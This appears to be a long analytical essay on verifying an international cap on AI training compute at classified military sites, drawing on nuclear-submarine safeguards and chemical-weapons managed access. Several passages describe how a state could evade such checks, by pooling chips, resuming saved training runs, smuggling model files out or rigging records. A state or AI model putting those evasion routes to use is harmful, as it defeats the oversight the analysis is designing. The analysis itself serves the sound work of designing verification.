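A capability ban would allow the harmless models that a cap rules out, but it would often take effect too late. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, the state might learn that a model was prohibited only after building it. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the state deleted every copy. For people who fear losing control of such a model, a test at the end of training may come after the danger has begun.

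A ban only on certain uses of AI would let a state train the most dangerous model it could and keep it in reserve. The Geneva Protocol had the same weakness. It left governments free to stockpile the weapons they had promised not to use, and they wrote the Biological Weapons Convention partly to close that gap. A ban on use could still be worth having for nuclear command or surveillance, but it would be a poor way to limit AI development.

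#### The price of ignoring purpose

A cap therefore requires the least disclosure in all four cases, and it avoids the argument about motives that followed the American projects of 2001. It would not have exposed the Soviet programme, because it does not reveal hidden sites. It also would not stop a government determined to make accusations, though inspectors could contradict accusations about a site they had measured.

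The number of computing operations is only a rough proxy for danger, so an agreement that ignored purpose and capability entirely would have to rely on lowering its cap as training methods improved. Negotiators may want to add a capability test for the few general models just below the cap, but not for narrow models or ordinary inference. That would confine intrusive inspections to the work that most resembles what the agreement prohibits.

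Inspectors could not enforce the limited exemption's closed list of purposes without seeing much of what the exemption is supposed to keep secret. They could check its limits on chips and training with far less access, so the exemption would have to rely mainly on those limits.

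## Whether a limit on quantity can contain the exemption

If the limit on exempt chips were low enough, inspectors might not need to see the work, because the chips could not produce a forbidden model however the ministry used them. The chemical weapons rules don't test this idea, because inspectors visit even the extra defence laboratory that may make only 10 kg a year. A closer precedent is uranium fuel for submarines, which a state can remove from inspection while its navy is using it.

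### Paragraph 14

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to make nuclear explosives, but VCDNP (2023), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, points out that it does not forbid them to use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as submarine reactors. When the IAEA's board set up a committee to settle what inspection agreements under the treaty should contain, the committee worked from a note by the agency's director general that already provided for material in non-peaceful use.

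The result was paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for these agreements, which diplomats usually call INFCIRC/153. Before using the paragraph, a state tells the agency about the activity and gives two assurances. One is that the activity will not break any promise to keep that particular material for peaceful purposes, such as a condition of sale. The other is that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives while it is outside inspection.

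The state and the agency then make an arrangement that suspends inspection only while the material is in the military activity. The arrangement identifies, as far as possible, how long the suspension will last or the circumstances in which it applies. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material in the country, and of any exports. Inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, such as when a civilian plant takes the spent fuel.

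The agency has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. Under the IAEA text, the agency's agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". So it cannot refuse on the grounds that the navy doesn't need a submarine, or ask how the reactor works.

Paragraph 14, the military exemption, sets no maximum quantity. The same model agreement does cap a different exemption, which a state can request for any small holding. It covers up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with uranium weighted by its enrichment, so a state could use the whole allowance on 5 kg of 20% enriched uranium or on 80 kg at 5%. A state that misused its whole allowance would still be far short of the agency's reference figure for one bomb, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

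### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No country has yet concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement, though three are negotiating one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* (November 2026).

Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna says the partners have agreed that no nuclear material will go to Australia until the arrangement is in place. The embassy reported in June 2026 that talks were continuing, including on the "material balance area", the zone in which the agency accounts for everything that enters and leaves.

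Brazil is building its own nuclear-powered submarine. In December 2021 it opened talks with the IAEA under the naval propulsion article of the inspection agreement it shares with Argentina (IAEA, 2024). Brazil (2022) reported that it had submitted a first proposal for special procedures in May 2022. More than four years after the talks opened, Brazil and the IAEA are still negotiating.

South Korea formally asked to begin talks in September 2026 and held its first technical consultation with the agency on 8 October. It intends to make its fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, and to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s. A foreign ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the main difficulty was protecting military secrets while letting the agency verify that nobody diverted material. The official added that the United States would not supply nuclear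 material if the talks with the agency went badly.

That gives the agency some leverage that paragraph 14 does not provide. Countries that export AI chips could impose a similar condition on most buyers. It would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it would work less and less on China as its factories improve.

Governments also disagree about who should approve an arrangement. China's ambassador, Li Song, told the IAEA board on 18 November that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. Britain, speaking for the AUKUS partners in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), promised that Australia's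 finished arrangement would go to the board "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board could reject it.

### A route to a bomb

The more serious dispute is whether the paragraph helps a state build nuclear weapons. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine* that the three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its inspections. Rauf expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. One tonne of uranium enriched to 93% contains enough uranium-235 for 37 bombs by the IAEA's reference figure. A state could remove some fuel and report that all of it was at sea, where inspectors could not look.

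The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote the provision for them, and that Australia's arrangement will let the agency keep meeting its technical objectives. They are probably right about the law, but a lawful exemption can still be hard to check, and nobody can judge how well this exemption will work until a state publishes an arrangement. South Korea's choice of fuel reduces the danger considerably, because South Korea would have to enrich the uranium much further to make a bomb.

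Critics worry as much about later applicants as about these three. An article on InDepthNews argues that the first arrangements will set precedents for every state without nuclear weapons that wants nuclear-powered submarines. The first AI exemption granted to a defence ministry would set a precedent in the same way.

### Eighty chips

An AI exemption could have the ceiling that paragraph 14 lacks. The aim would be to set it so low that a ministry could misuse every exempt chip for a whole year and still not complete a forbidden training run. On the usual assumptions, 990 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, one H100 working for a year performs:

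990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

At 16-bit precision, about 80 H100-equivalents would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the exemption could cover about that many. At 8-bit precision, which is about twice as fast, 40 would reach it. Some newer chips also handle 4-bit arithmetic, at about four times their 16-bit speed. The draft's unit adjusts for precision, so this extra speed would not make a chip count as more H100-equivalents, and 20 would be enough to reach the cap.

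The ceiling rises in proportion to the limit on training:

| Limit on one training run | Chips exempt for a year, 16-bit training | Chips exempt for a year, 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The top row matters because the draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. A ministry with 80 exempt chips could train a powerful commercial model past that limit in about five weeks. To rule this out, the exemption would have to shrink to eight chips, or one server.

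A yearly calculation also assumes that training starts over every January. A ministry could save its half-finished model in December and carry on, and outsiders would not know. Over five years, 80 chips could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so an exemption meant to last that long should cover only 16 chips to keep the total to 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would also leave clusters of fewer than 16 chips unregistered, but they reach that threshold by assuming faster arithmetic over two years.

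Allies could pool their allowances too. If each of NATO's 32 members had 80 exempt chips and they all worked on one model, they would have 2,560 chips and could reach the cap in less than 12 days. The agreement would need a rule against pooling, but the exemption would make that rule hard to enforce.

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, the 80-chip limit would have to drop to 27 after one year and nine after two to hold the risk steady.

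### Against what defence ministries already have

The best public figures for comparison come from the supercomputers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado, the Los Alamos machine on which OpenAI installed a model, has about 2,560 chips of the H100's generation, or 32 times the allowance. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 processors that each roughly match an H100 at 16-bit precision, or 550 times the allowance. These machines mainly run simulations, so their size shows only how much computing power the laboratories could use for AI.

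A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be high enough to exempt Venado, and a limit of 10^27 would exempt both machines. But 10^26 FLOP is more than 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. How much defence computing could go undeclared therefore depends on how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model. A government that worries only about models above 10^27 FLOP could exempt nearly all the computers its laboratories are known to have, whereas one that accepts the MIRI draft's cap could exempt only a small server room.

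A small server room would still be useful. Eighty chips running a model with 100 billion parameters could process up to about 158,000 tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would process well over a billion tokens a day, or roughly a billion words. That might be ample for a military headquarters that wants reports summarised, but it would be far too little for an agency that runs all its intercepts and drone video through a model.

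The small allowance would also add little to what a cheating state could already do. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state willing to break the agreement could therefore hide 80 chips even without an exemption. The exemption would let it have another 80 legally, which is only slightly worse.

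The illustrative terms for a limited exemption set a ceiling of 2,000 chips, which is too many to exempt without checks. A ministry might accept managed access for most of its AI hardware if a few dozen chips were free from inspection.

### What comes back

The comparison with submarine fuel no longer holds once the secret work is over. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. When a navy returns its spent fuel, inspectors can in principle measure it and compare it with what was supplied. If 30 kg of uranium-235 is missing and the reactor cannot have consumed it, the state has to explain where it went.

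This measurement may come three decades late, because the reactors that Australia will receive can run for the submarine's whole life. To calculate how much uranium a reactor had consumed, inspectors would also need to know how heavily it had been used, which navies keep secret. But the uranium can only be in one place at a time, so fuel inside a submarine cannot also be in a bomb.

Computing leaves behind nothing comparable that could be counted later. After a year of secret work, the chips look the same whether they trained a model or summarised diplomatic cables, and the electricity has become heat. The only product is a file. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so a later count would not reveal that a copy had been taken.

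Nuclear inspectors do not have to prove what a state did with missing uranium. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspections are meant partly to detect the diversion of material "for purposes unknown". An AI inspectorate could apply the same principle to missing chips, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes confidential inventories of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants send to the IAEA. She considers this hard to do at present because no international body exists to demand such lists. Even if one did, the inventory would be like a list of reactors, in that it would show how much computing the site could do but not what it had produced.

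A ceiling therefore limits the size of the model an exempt site could produce, but it doesn't show what the site actually produced. A state could use eighty chips for a year to train a harmless radar model, or to make a commercial model better at breaking into networks. It could also run thousands of small experiments on them to find a more efficient way of training. The resulting method might fit on a few pages, and the state could use it at a hidden site to build a model that would otherwise need several times as many chips. The MIRI draft restricts such research everywhere, but the research would be easier to hide on an unseen cluster.

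### Separate rooms and slow cables

One remedy is to split the exempt chips into groups too small to be useful for training. Five groups of 16, in different buildings with no link between them, would each need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Each could still run a model for analysts, since inference rarely needs more than a server or two at a time. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspection can apply again to small amounts of exempt material if a state stores or processes them together with inspected material. An AI agreement could similarly end the exemption for any group that a state connects to another cluster.

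Another remedy is to let the chips stay together but slow the connections between them, which hampers training much more than inference. The MIRI draft would let inspectors impose such limits, and they could allow a larger exemption. Suppose that a site has 2,000 chips in servers of eight, and that each server may exchange no more than 25 gigabits a second with the others. (The draft uses 25 gigabits a second in deciding whether separate machines count as one cluster.)

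In ordinary training, each server processes its own share of the data, and the servers then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 30 billion parameters and four million tokens per step, the arithmetic for each step would take a little under one second. Each server would then send and receive about 120 gigabytes, which takes 38 seconds over the slow link. Because the site would spend nearly all its time waiting, it would train about 43 times more slowly than with fast cables. Its yearly total would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap, even though it has 25 times as many chips as the simple ceiling allows.

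Engineers can recover much of the lost speed by having the servers work alone for 100 steps before combining their results. The servers then do about 91 seconds of arithmetic for each 38-second exchange, and the site runs at about 70% of its full speed. At that rate, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks. Researchers have trained models with similarly infrequent exchanges, though usually smaller models and sometimes with a loss of quality. The same methods make separate rooms a weaker safeguard, because a courier could carry the results between buildings on a hard drive.

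Slow links would also restrict permitted work. A model too large for one server would run badly, so the ministry might have to use smaller models than companies in rival countries do. The ministry would have to let inspectors or their instruments into the server room to confirm that no faster cable was in place.

### Models leaving the site

The remaining option is to control what leaves an exempt site. A simple rule would let finished models enter but forbid any model to leave. An agency that only runs models could accept this easily, because its analysts need the models' answers, not the model files.

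An outsider could enforce part of the rule by measuring how much data leaves, without reading any of it. Suppose the 80 chips run at full speed and write one token of summary for every hundred they read. They would produce about 1,600 tokens, or six kilobytes, a second. At that rate, a 200-gigabyte model would take a year to send out, and the analysts would get nothing in the meantime. A meter on the line would therefore make it very slow to smuggle out a large model, but it would do much less to stop small files. A state can store its changes to a public model separately from the model itself, and a one-gigabyte file of such changes would get out in under two days.

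The bigger gap is that somebody could carry the file out by hand. Companies that guard their models against thieves can search their staff, but here the state that owns the site employs the guards and may itself want the file to leave. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 watched the gates of former missile factories without going inside. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile, but a search at a gate would not reliably find a memory card. The agreement could require that every storage device be counted on the way in and destroyed on the premises, but the count would miss any device the state had not declared.

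A total ban on exports would also defeat the purpose of some permitted work, such as training a radar model that a ministry intends to put in radars. Paragraph 14 suggests a way to handle this, since inspection resumes when fuel returns to peaceful use. Likewise, a model would come under the ordinary rules when it left an exempt site. The ministry would declare it, give its size and let inspectors test it before anyone else could use it.

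Inspectors could count the model's parameters from the file, but they could not tell how many tokens it had trained on, so they could not calculate the compute. A billion-parameter model is very unlikely to have reached the cap of 10^24 FLOP, because that would take more than 160 trillion tokens. A 100-billion-parameter model would reach it with fewer than two trillion, so its size would not show that it had stayed under the cap. The ministry might also refuse to hand over a model trained on secret documents, since a tester could sometimes get it to repeat parts of them.

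A register of permitted models would make smuggling less rewarding. Each declared model would have a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's file. Altering the model would change the number, so inspectors at ordinary data centres could compare fingerprints without examining the models. A state that had secretly trained a model could then run it only on exempt or hidden chips, and the 80-chip limit would restrict how widely it could use the model as well as how large a model it could train. But the other parties would have to verify which model was running at every large civilian site, which is much more work than checking that no large training run was under way. Even on 80 chips, a model good at breaking into networks could do a great deal of damage.

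## Whether a classified site can be checked without exposing its secrets

A ministry that wants more secret computing than a small exemption allows would have to let inspectors in. Chemical weapons inspectors already have a procedure for entering military sites, called managed access, and several governments have practised it. However, it was designed for buildings and chemicals, and some of its rules don't work when the suspected item is a computer.

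### What a host may hide

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists measures a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off devices that display data. They may limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present, so that it reveals nothing else about what the site makes. In a sensitive building, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms instead of seeing them all. If they choose 10 of 40 rooms, they have a one-in-four chance of entering any particular room.

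In return, the host must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use national security to conceal a breach. When it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern in another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report records how much access the host gave, so the other members will know if it withheld a great deal.

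Part X also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The accuser may send an observer, but the host can refuse to admit one. An AI agreement could include the same rule, so that, say, Swiss and Brazilian engineers would inspect American and Chinese sites. A defence ministry would probably accept them more readily than inspectors from its main rival, whom the MIRI draft would use. But it might be hard to find enough engineers who know the most advanced hardware and have no ties to either country.

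### An inspection that nobody has requested

Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which one member state requests because it suspects another. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, makes such an inspection hard to stop. The Executive Council has 12 hours to block it, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Blocking it requires three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

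Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that other decisions of substance need two-thirds of the council, or 28 votes. He adds that the negotiators saw judging compliance as a political matter, with the council in the central role. An accuser can therefore get inspectors into a site quite easily but still fail to get a formal finding against the host.

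The host learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they may stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

This timetable works for chemical weapons inspections because nerve agent leaves traces that inspectors can find days later. It would not work for computing, because the cluster of 20,000 chips could complete three forbidden training runs in 108 hours, and an operator can delete records much faster than that. AI inspectors would have to rely on records they had secured before anyone became suspicious.

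Nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a real dispute. No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for special missions, for example in Syria and Britain.

One reason may be the political weight of a request. Cooper (1990), a British adviser to the negotiations, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that challenge inspections were originally conceived as rather dramatic measures of last resort. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not requested an inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) says governments also worry that a request could expose their intelligence sources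 or provoke an inspection in return. Both worries would apply to AI, especially between two countries with large secret programmes.

The OPCW still trains inspectors in case a member requests an inspection. In May 2025, 13 of them practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But 51 of the 193 members had not yet named the points of entry for inspection teams, although the convention requires them to.

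### Practice at military sites

The best evidence about managed access comes from trials, which Britain began before the convention existed. In June 1989 William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told negotiators in Geneva that British officials had held trial inspections at ammunition stores and would move on to more sensitive sites. He admitted that nobody was yet sure how to reconcile rigorous checks with legitimate secrets (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninth Plenary Meeting*, 1989).

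Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, shows that the Ministry of Defence had completed six practice inspections at government sites by November 1990. Britain and Germany also held two practice inspections together, and CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists their joint report of February 1991.

John Walker of the Foreign Office summarised the lessons of the British trials at the workshop Tucker organised in 2002. His first was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", though the host has to prepare the site carefully. Hosts gained credibility by being open wherever they had no secret to protect, but inspectors suspected that a host who seemed too helpful was steering them. Inspectors needed to follow paper trails and look for anomalies, and the paperwork that domestic law already required of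 a site could help them.

These findings are encouraging, but the British programme mainly tested whether an honest host could show it was complying while keeping its secrets, so it is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a dishonest one. The United States, India, Pakistan and several other countries had also held trials by 2002. Tucker notes that all the exercises used teams of about ten people, whereas a major military site might need many more.

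Real inspectors have also visited military sites, though only on routine inspections. Britain received 28 of these between April 1997 and June 1999, 19 of them at defence or former defence facilities, and a minister told parliament that all had gone well (Hansard, 1999). Armed forces can evidently tolerate foreign inspectors on their bases when the inspectors are looking for chemicals.

### The computer as the object of inspection

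At a data centre, a host could comply fully with Part X and still defeat its purpose. It could log off all 20,000 chips and cover the screens before showing the inspectors around. The inspectors could count the cabinets and perhaps trace some of the cables, but they would not learn what the chips had been doing.

Inspectors at a chemical plant can usually ignore the computers and swab the pipes. In a data centre, the evidence is often in the same file as the secret. For example, a log that shows a model only answered questions may also contain the questions, so covering the file to protect them would also hide the evidence.

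An AI agreement would therefore have to remove AI computers from the equipment a host may switch off. It could still let the host hide documents, questions and answers, but require records of when each chip ran, how large a model it held and how much data passed between chips. Most of these records would come from the host's own machines. The British experience with paperwork suggests comparing them with records that the operator did not create for inspectors, such as electricity bills, delivery notes and repair invoices.

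Paperwork alone cannot show that a chip was running a model rather than training one. Inspectors would need instruments to establish that, and each kind of instrument reveals something different about the work.

### Measuring power and network traffic

The least intrusive instruments are power meters and counters on the network cables, which sit outside the chips and record no documents. During a large training run, power use and traffic tend to rise and fall together, whereas the inference load depends more on how many questions people ask.

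Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone would be enough to catch a well-resourced state trying to conceal a violation. They think the method might work if inspectors could briefly see the operator's code and so learn what power pattern each kind of work produces. A ministry might agree to demonstrate these patterns by running an unclassified model on the same machines.

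Total electricity use is easier to measure than patterns of use, but the measurement has to be very precise. At about 28 megawatts, the cluster of 20,000 chips would use some 60,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 980 megawatt-hours, or 1.6% of that total. To rule out the run from the total alone, inspectors would have to account for the rest of the electricity with an error smaller than 980 megawatt-hours. Good meters are accurate enough, but it is harder to calculate how much electricity a declared job should have used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved research problems.

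Power readings could also reveal more than a ministry expects. A minute-by-minute record of an intelligence agency's power use would show when its analysts were busy, and a sudden rise might warn a rival of a military operation. Daily averages would hide such a rise, but also the pattern needed to distinguish training from inference. A sealed computer at the site could analyse the detailed readings and release only the conclusion, provided both sides trusted the computer.

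### Groups of 128 chips

Slow connections could help contain a small exempt site, and could also make large training runs impractical at an inspected site. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else.

Suppose such a group runs a model with 100 billion parameters. At the 40% utilisation assumed throughout, it could process about 250,000 tokens, or roughly one megabyte of text, a second. If several groups tried to train the same model together, each would have to send the others about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every exchange. That would take more than two days over a link just fast enough for the text.

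Big models run badly when fast connections are limited to single servers, and the larger group avoids this problem. Together, 128 H100s have enough memory for a model with several trillion parameters, so analysts could still use a very capable one.

An agency that processes drone video would need a much faster connection into each group, but the outgoing connection could stay slow because the model would still write its reports as text. To train together, chips in different groups have to send data as well as receive it, so inspectors could limit the outgoing traffic alone.

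Inspectors would learn how many chips the site has and how they are connected, but would see no documents or code. They would have to check the wiring in person, and then either come back to recheck it or leave cameras and seals in place. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, which makes this one of the most mature options.

The agreement's technical staff would have to review the speed limit regularly, because training methods that need fewer exchanges weaken it. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside a single group, where 128 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 228 days.

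### Re-running a sample of the work

A state could also declare each job and let inspectors repeat a few of them. Scher and Thiergart describe a register of everything the chips did. The operator would use it to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors would then need to know whether the register is accurate.

For inference, the operator would keep each question, each answer and a copy of the model. Inspectors would rerun some of the recorded questions through the same model on a separate computer. If the answers did not match, something would be wrong with the record. For training, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would repeat the training between two of them. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because chips can round numbers differently when they do the same job twice.

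To prevent later changes, the operator could give inspectors a fingerprint of each day's records, like the fingerprints in a register of permitted models.

A small number of checks can be enough. The 20,000 chips make up 2,500 eight-chip servers, which run for 5.4 million server-hours in 90 days. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 88,000 of those server-hours. If a false record always fails the test, a random sample of 183 server-hours has a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. A single eight-chip server could repeat the work from all 183 in less than eight days.

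This would expose only about one part in 30,000 of the agency's work, but even that is a lot of text, since one server could process about 57 million tokens of intercepted messages in an hour. The agency could not hand that over, so the repeat would have to happen on a computer that neither side could read or secretly control. The host might keep this computer in a guarded room at its own site and destroy its storage after each check, while inspectors confirmed that it had repeated the job.

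Both papers treat this computer as a major obstacle. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say somebody still has to build small clusters that rivals can secure together. They also want better tests for code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run dishonestly. If such code and data could pass, the 95% figure would be too high.

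Some military work would be even harder to repeat than intelligence analysis. At the American nuclear weapons laboratories, a sample of the work might contain a warhead design, so inspectors would need another way to show that the machines had not trained a model.

### A red light or a green light

Nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem. An inspector could confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring the radiation it gives off, but the full measurement would reveal details of the design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

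Britain and Norway spent three years working on this and on managed access, according to the UK Government (2010). In June 2009 they held an exercise in Norway in which the Norwegians played the country with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of weapons material, so the exercise tested procedures without risking warhead secrets.

Both sides have to trust such a device. The host needs to be sure that it won't store or transmit the full measurement, and the inspectors need to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show a green light. The two sides can design it together from simple parts and build several identical copies. The inspectors can then choose one copy for the measurement and another to take apart.

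The AI counterpart would sit beside the chips and check, for example, whether any training run had passed 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Like an information barrier, the device would process secret data but release only the result. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor attached to each chip that could save copies of the chip's memory and restrict which other chips it communicates with. A tamper-detecting case would destroy the chip if anyone interfered with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

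A third approach uses security features inside the chip. This could give inspectors the fullest view of a chip's work, but it depends on trusting the manufacturer. China would have to rely on features designed by American companies, and the United States on Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among this approach's severe security problems and warn that states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

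The treaty would have to fix which questions can be asked. One answer about the size of a run reveals little, but a rival who could ask a new question every day would gradually learn a lot about the site. A computer is also harder to test than a warhead because it keeps changing. Inspectors can measure a warhead once and seal its container, but a device checking AI chips would have to keep working for as long as the chips did.

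False alarms would also add up. If each of 2,500 servers had a device that gave one answer a day, inspectors would receive 225,000 answers in 90 days. Even if only one answer in 10,000 were a false alarm, they would have more than 20 to resolve. Inspectors could not tell from an alarm alone what had gone wrong, so the state would have to reveal more or leave the alarm unresolved. The designers would need a second test for such cases that revealed no more than the first.

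### How soon the instruments could be ready

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the long run. Their working paper, which drew on 18 expert interviews, identifies six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: features inside the chips, devices on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think each method could provide meaningful evidence by itself, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they think states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

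They also designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 20,000-chip cluster is that large, but the forbidden run inside it could be much smaller, since about 325 chips running for all 90 days would reach 10^24 FLOP. The estimates may therefore be too optimistic for an agreement with a cap as low as the MIRI draft's.

Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research before anyone could use them. But they think states could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Relying on physical access is reassuring for a commercial data centre, but at a military site it means letting more foreigners into the building, which is what the ministry most wants to avoid.

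Interviews and whistleblowing need no new hardware, but they are hard to use in a classified programme. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret military project employs few people and selects them partly for loyalty. An interviewer who asks what a cluster did may also hear information unrelated to the agreement, so the host would want one of its officials present, which might frighten an honest witness.

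### Putting AI chips somewhere else

A simpler solution is to keep large AI clusters away from the most sensitive places. If a ministry put its AI chips in a separate building, with its own entrance and power supply, inspectors could examine the hardware without walking past a command centre or a codebreaking department. The host would have less to cover, and inspectors would encounter fewer closed rooms that might raise suspicion.

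Separation would also make some violations easier to prove. If the agreement allowed no more than a few dozen AI chips at a sensitive site, a thousand chips there would be a breach regardless of what they had computed. The limit could match the small number of chips that a state might exempt from inspection. An agency could, for example, keep 80 chips beside its most secret files and run everything else at a site with managed access.

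Some classified computing already takes place away from its users. OpenAI's models for the US Defense Department run only in the cloud, so a military user does not need the chips in the same building. An intelligence agency could likewise use a separate AI site over encrypted lines that it controls.

An agency that keeps its network isolated from outside systems would still object, because any connection could let an intruder in. Even a line to another building that never touched the internet would give the agency more equipment to protect. It would probably worry more about sending its most sensitive files to a site that foreign inspectors visit. Encryption protects the files on the way there, but the chips normally have to decrypt them before a model can read them.

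The agency would also object to the inspectors' devices. Its security staff exist to keep out equipment such as a foreign network monitor, and even a jointly designed device might have a hidden flaw. The agreement could reduce this risk by forbidding any connection between the monitor and the outside world. Inspectors would read the result from a display on site and write it on paper, which the host could check before they left. The inspectors would then learn of a violation only at their next visit, and a forbidden run that takes 35 hours could start and finish even between weekly visits.

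Armed forces object to separate AI sites for a different reason: an enemy could disable such a site or cut its lines at the start of a war. They would want spare sites and some chips at their own headquarters. Each additional site would need inspections, and allowing chips at too many headquarters would bring back the problem that separation was meant to solve.

Moving existing machines would be expensive, and would not help where sensitive work and AI work share chips, as they may at the weapons laboratories. Separation is most practical for data centres that a ministry has not yet built. An agreement could require separation at new sites and give existing ones several years to comply.

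### What could be proved about the 20,000 chips

Suppose the state says the cluster spent the 90 days running a finished model for intelligence analysts. What inspectors could establish depends heavily on whether the checks began before the computing started.

| Check | In place before the 90 days | Begun afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Managed-access visits | The number of chips and how the operator connected them | The present hardware and wiring only |
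| Power and traffic meters | Whether the pattern looked more like training or inference | The total on the electricity bills |
| Slow links between groups of 128 chips | No group could have reached 10^24 FLOP | Nothing about the 90 days |
| Re-running a sample | A 95% chance of catching a forbidden run with 183 checks | Weak evidence, because nobody fixed the records at the time |
| Yes-or-no device | A direct answer, if both sides trust the device | Nothing about the 90 days |

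The slow links would give the clearest result while exposing the least. In 90 days, one group of 128 chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 39% of the cap. If inspectors had confirmed the wiring at the start and found the seals intact at the end, the state would not have to show them any documents.

That assurance would not last all year, because a group could save a half-finished model and continue training it later. Random checks during the year could detect this. To reach the cap within a year, a single group would have to spend at least 62% of its time on the forbidden run. Four random checks on each of the 156 groups would therefore have about a 98% chance of catching it, again assuming that false records always fail a check. The 624 checks would take one eight-chip server 26 days.

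The MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models, is much harder to enforce. One group could reach it in 23 days. Without the slow links, inspectors would need about 1,840 samples from the whole cluster, instead of 183, to have the same 95% chance of catching a run of that size.

A higher limit would make inspection easier. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, 17 samples would be enough. With a limit of 10^26, the cluster could not have exceeded it in 90 days of 16-bit training, so inspectors would need to know little more than the number of chips. However, 8-bit training could take the cluster just past the limit. Governments that want to protect military secrets therefore have a reason to prefer a high limit, even if they agree with MIRI's researchers about the danger.

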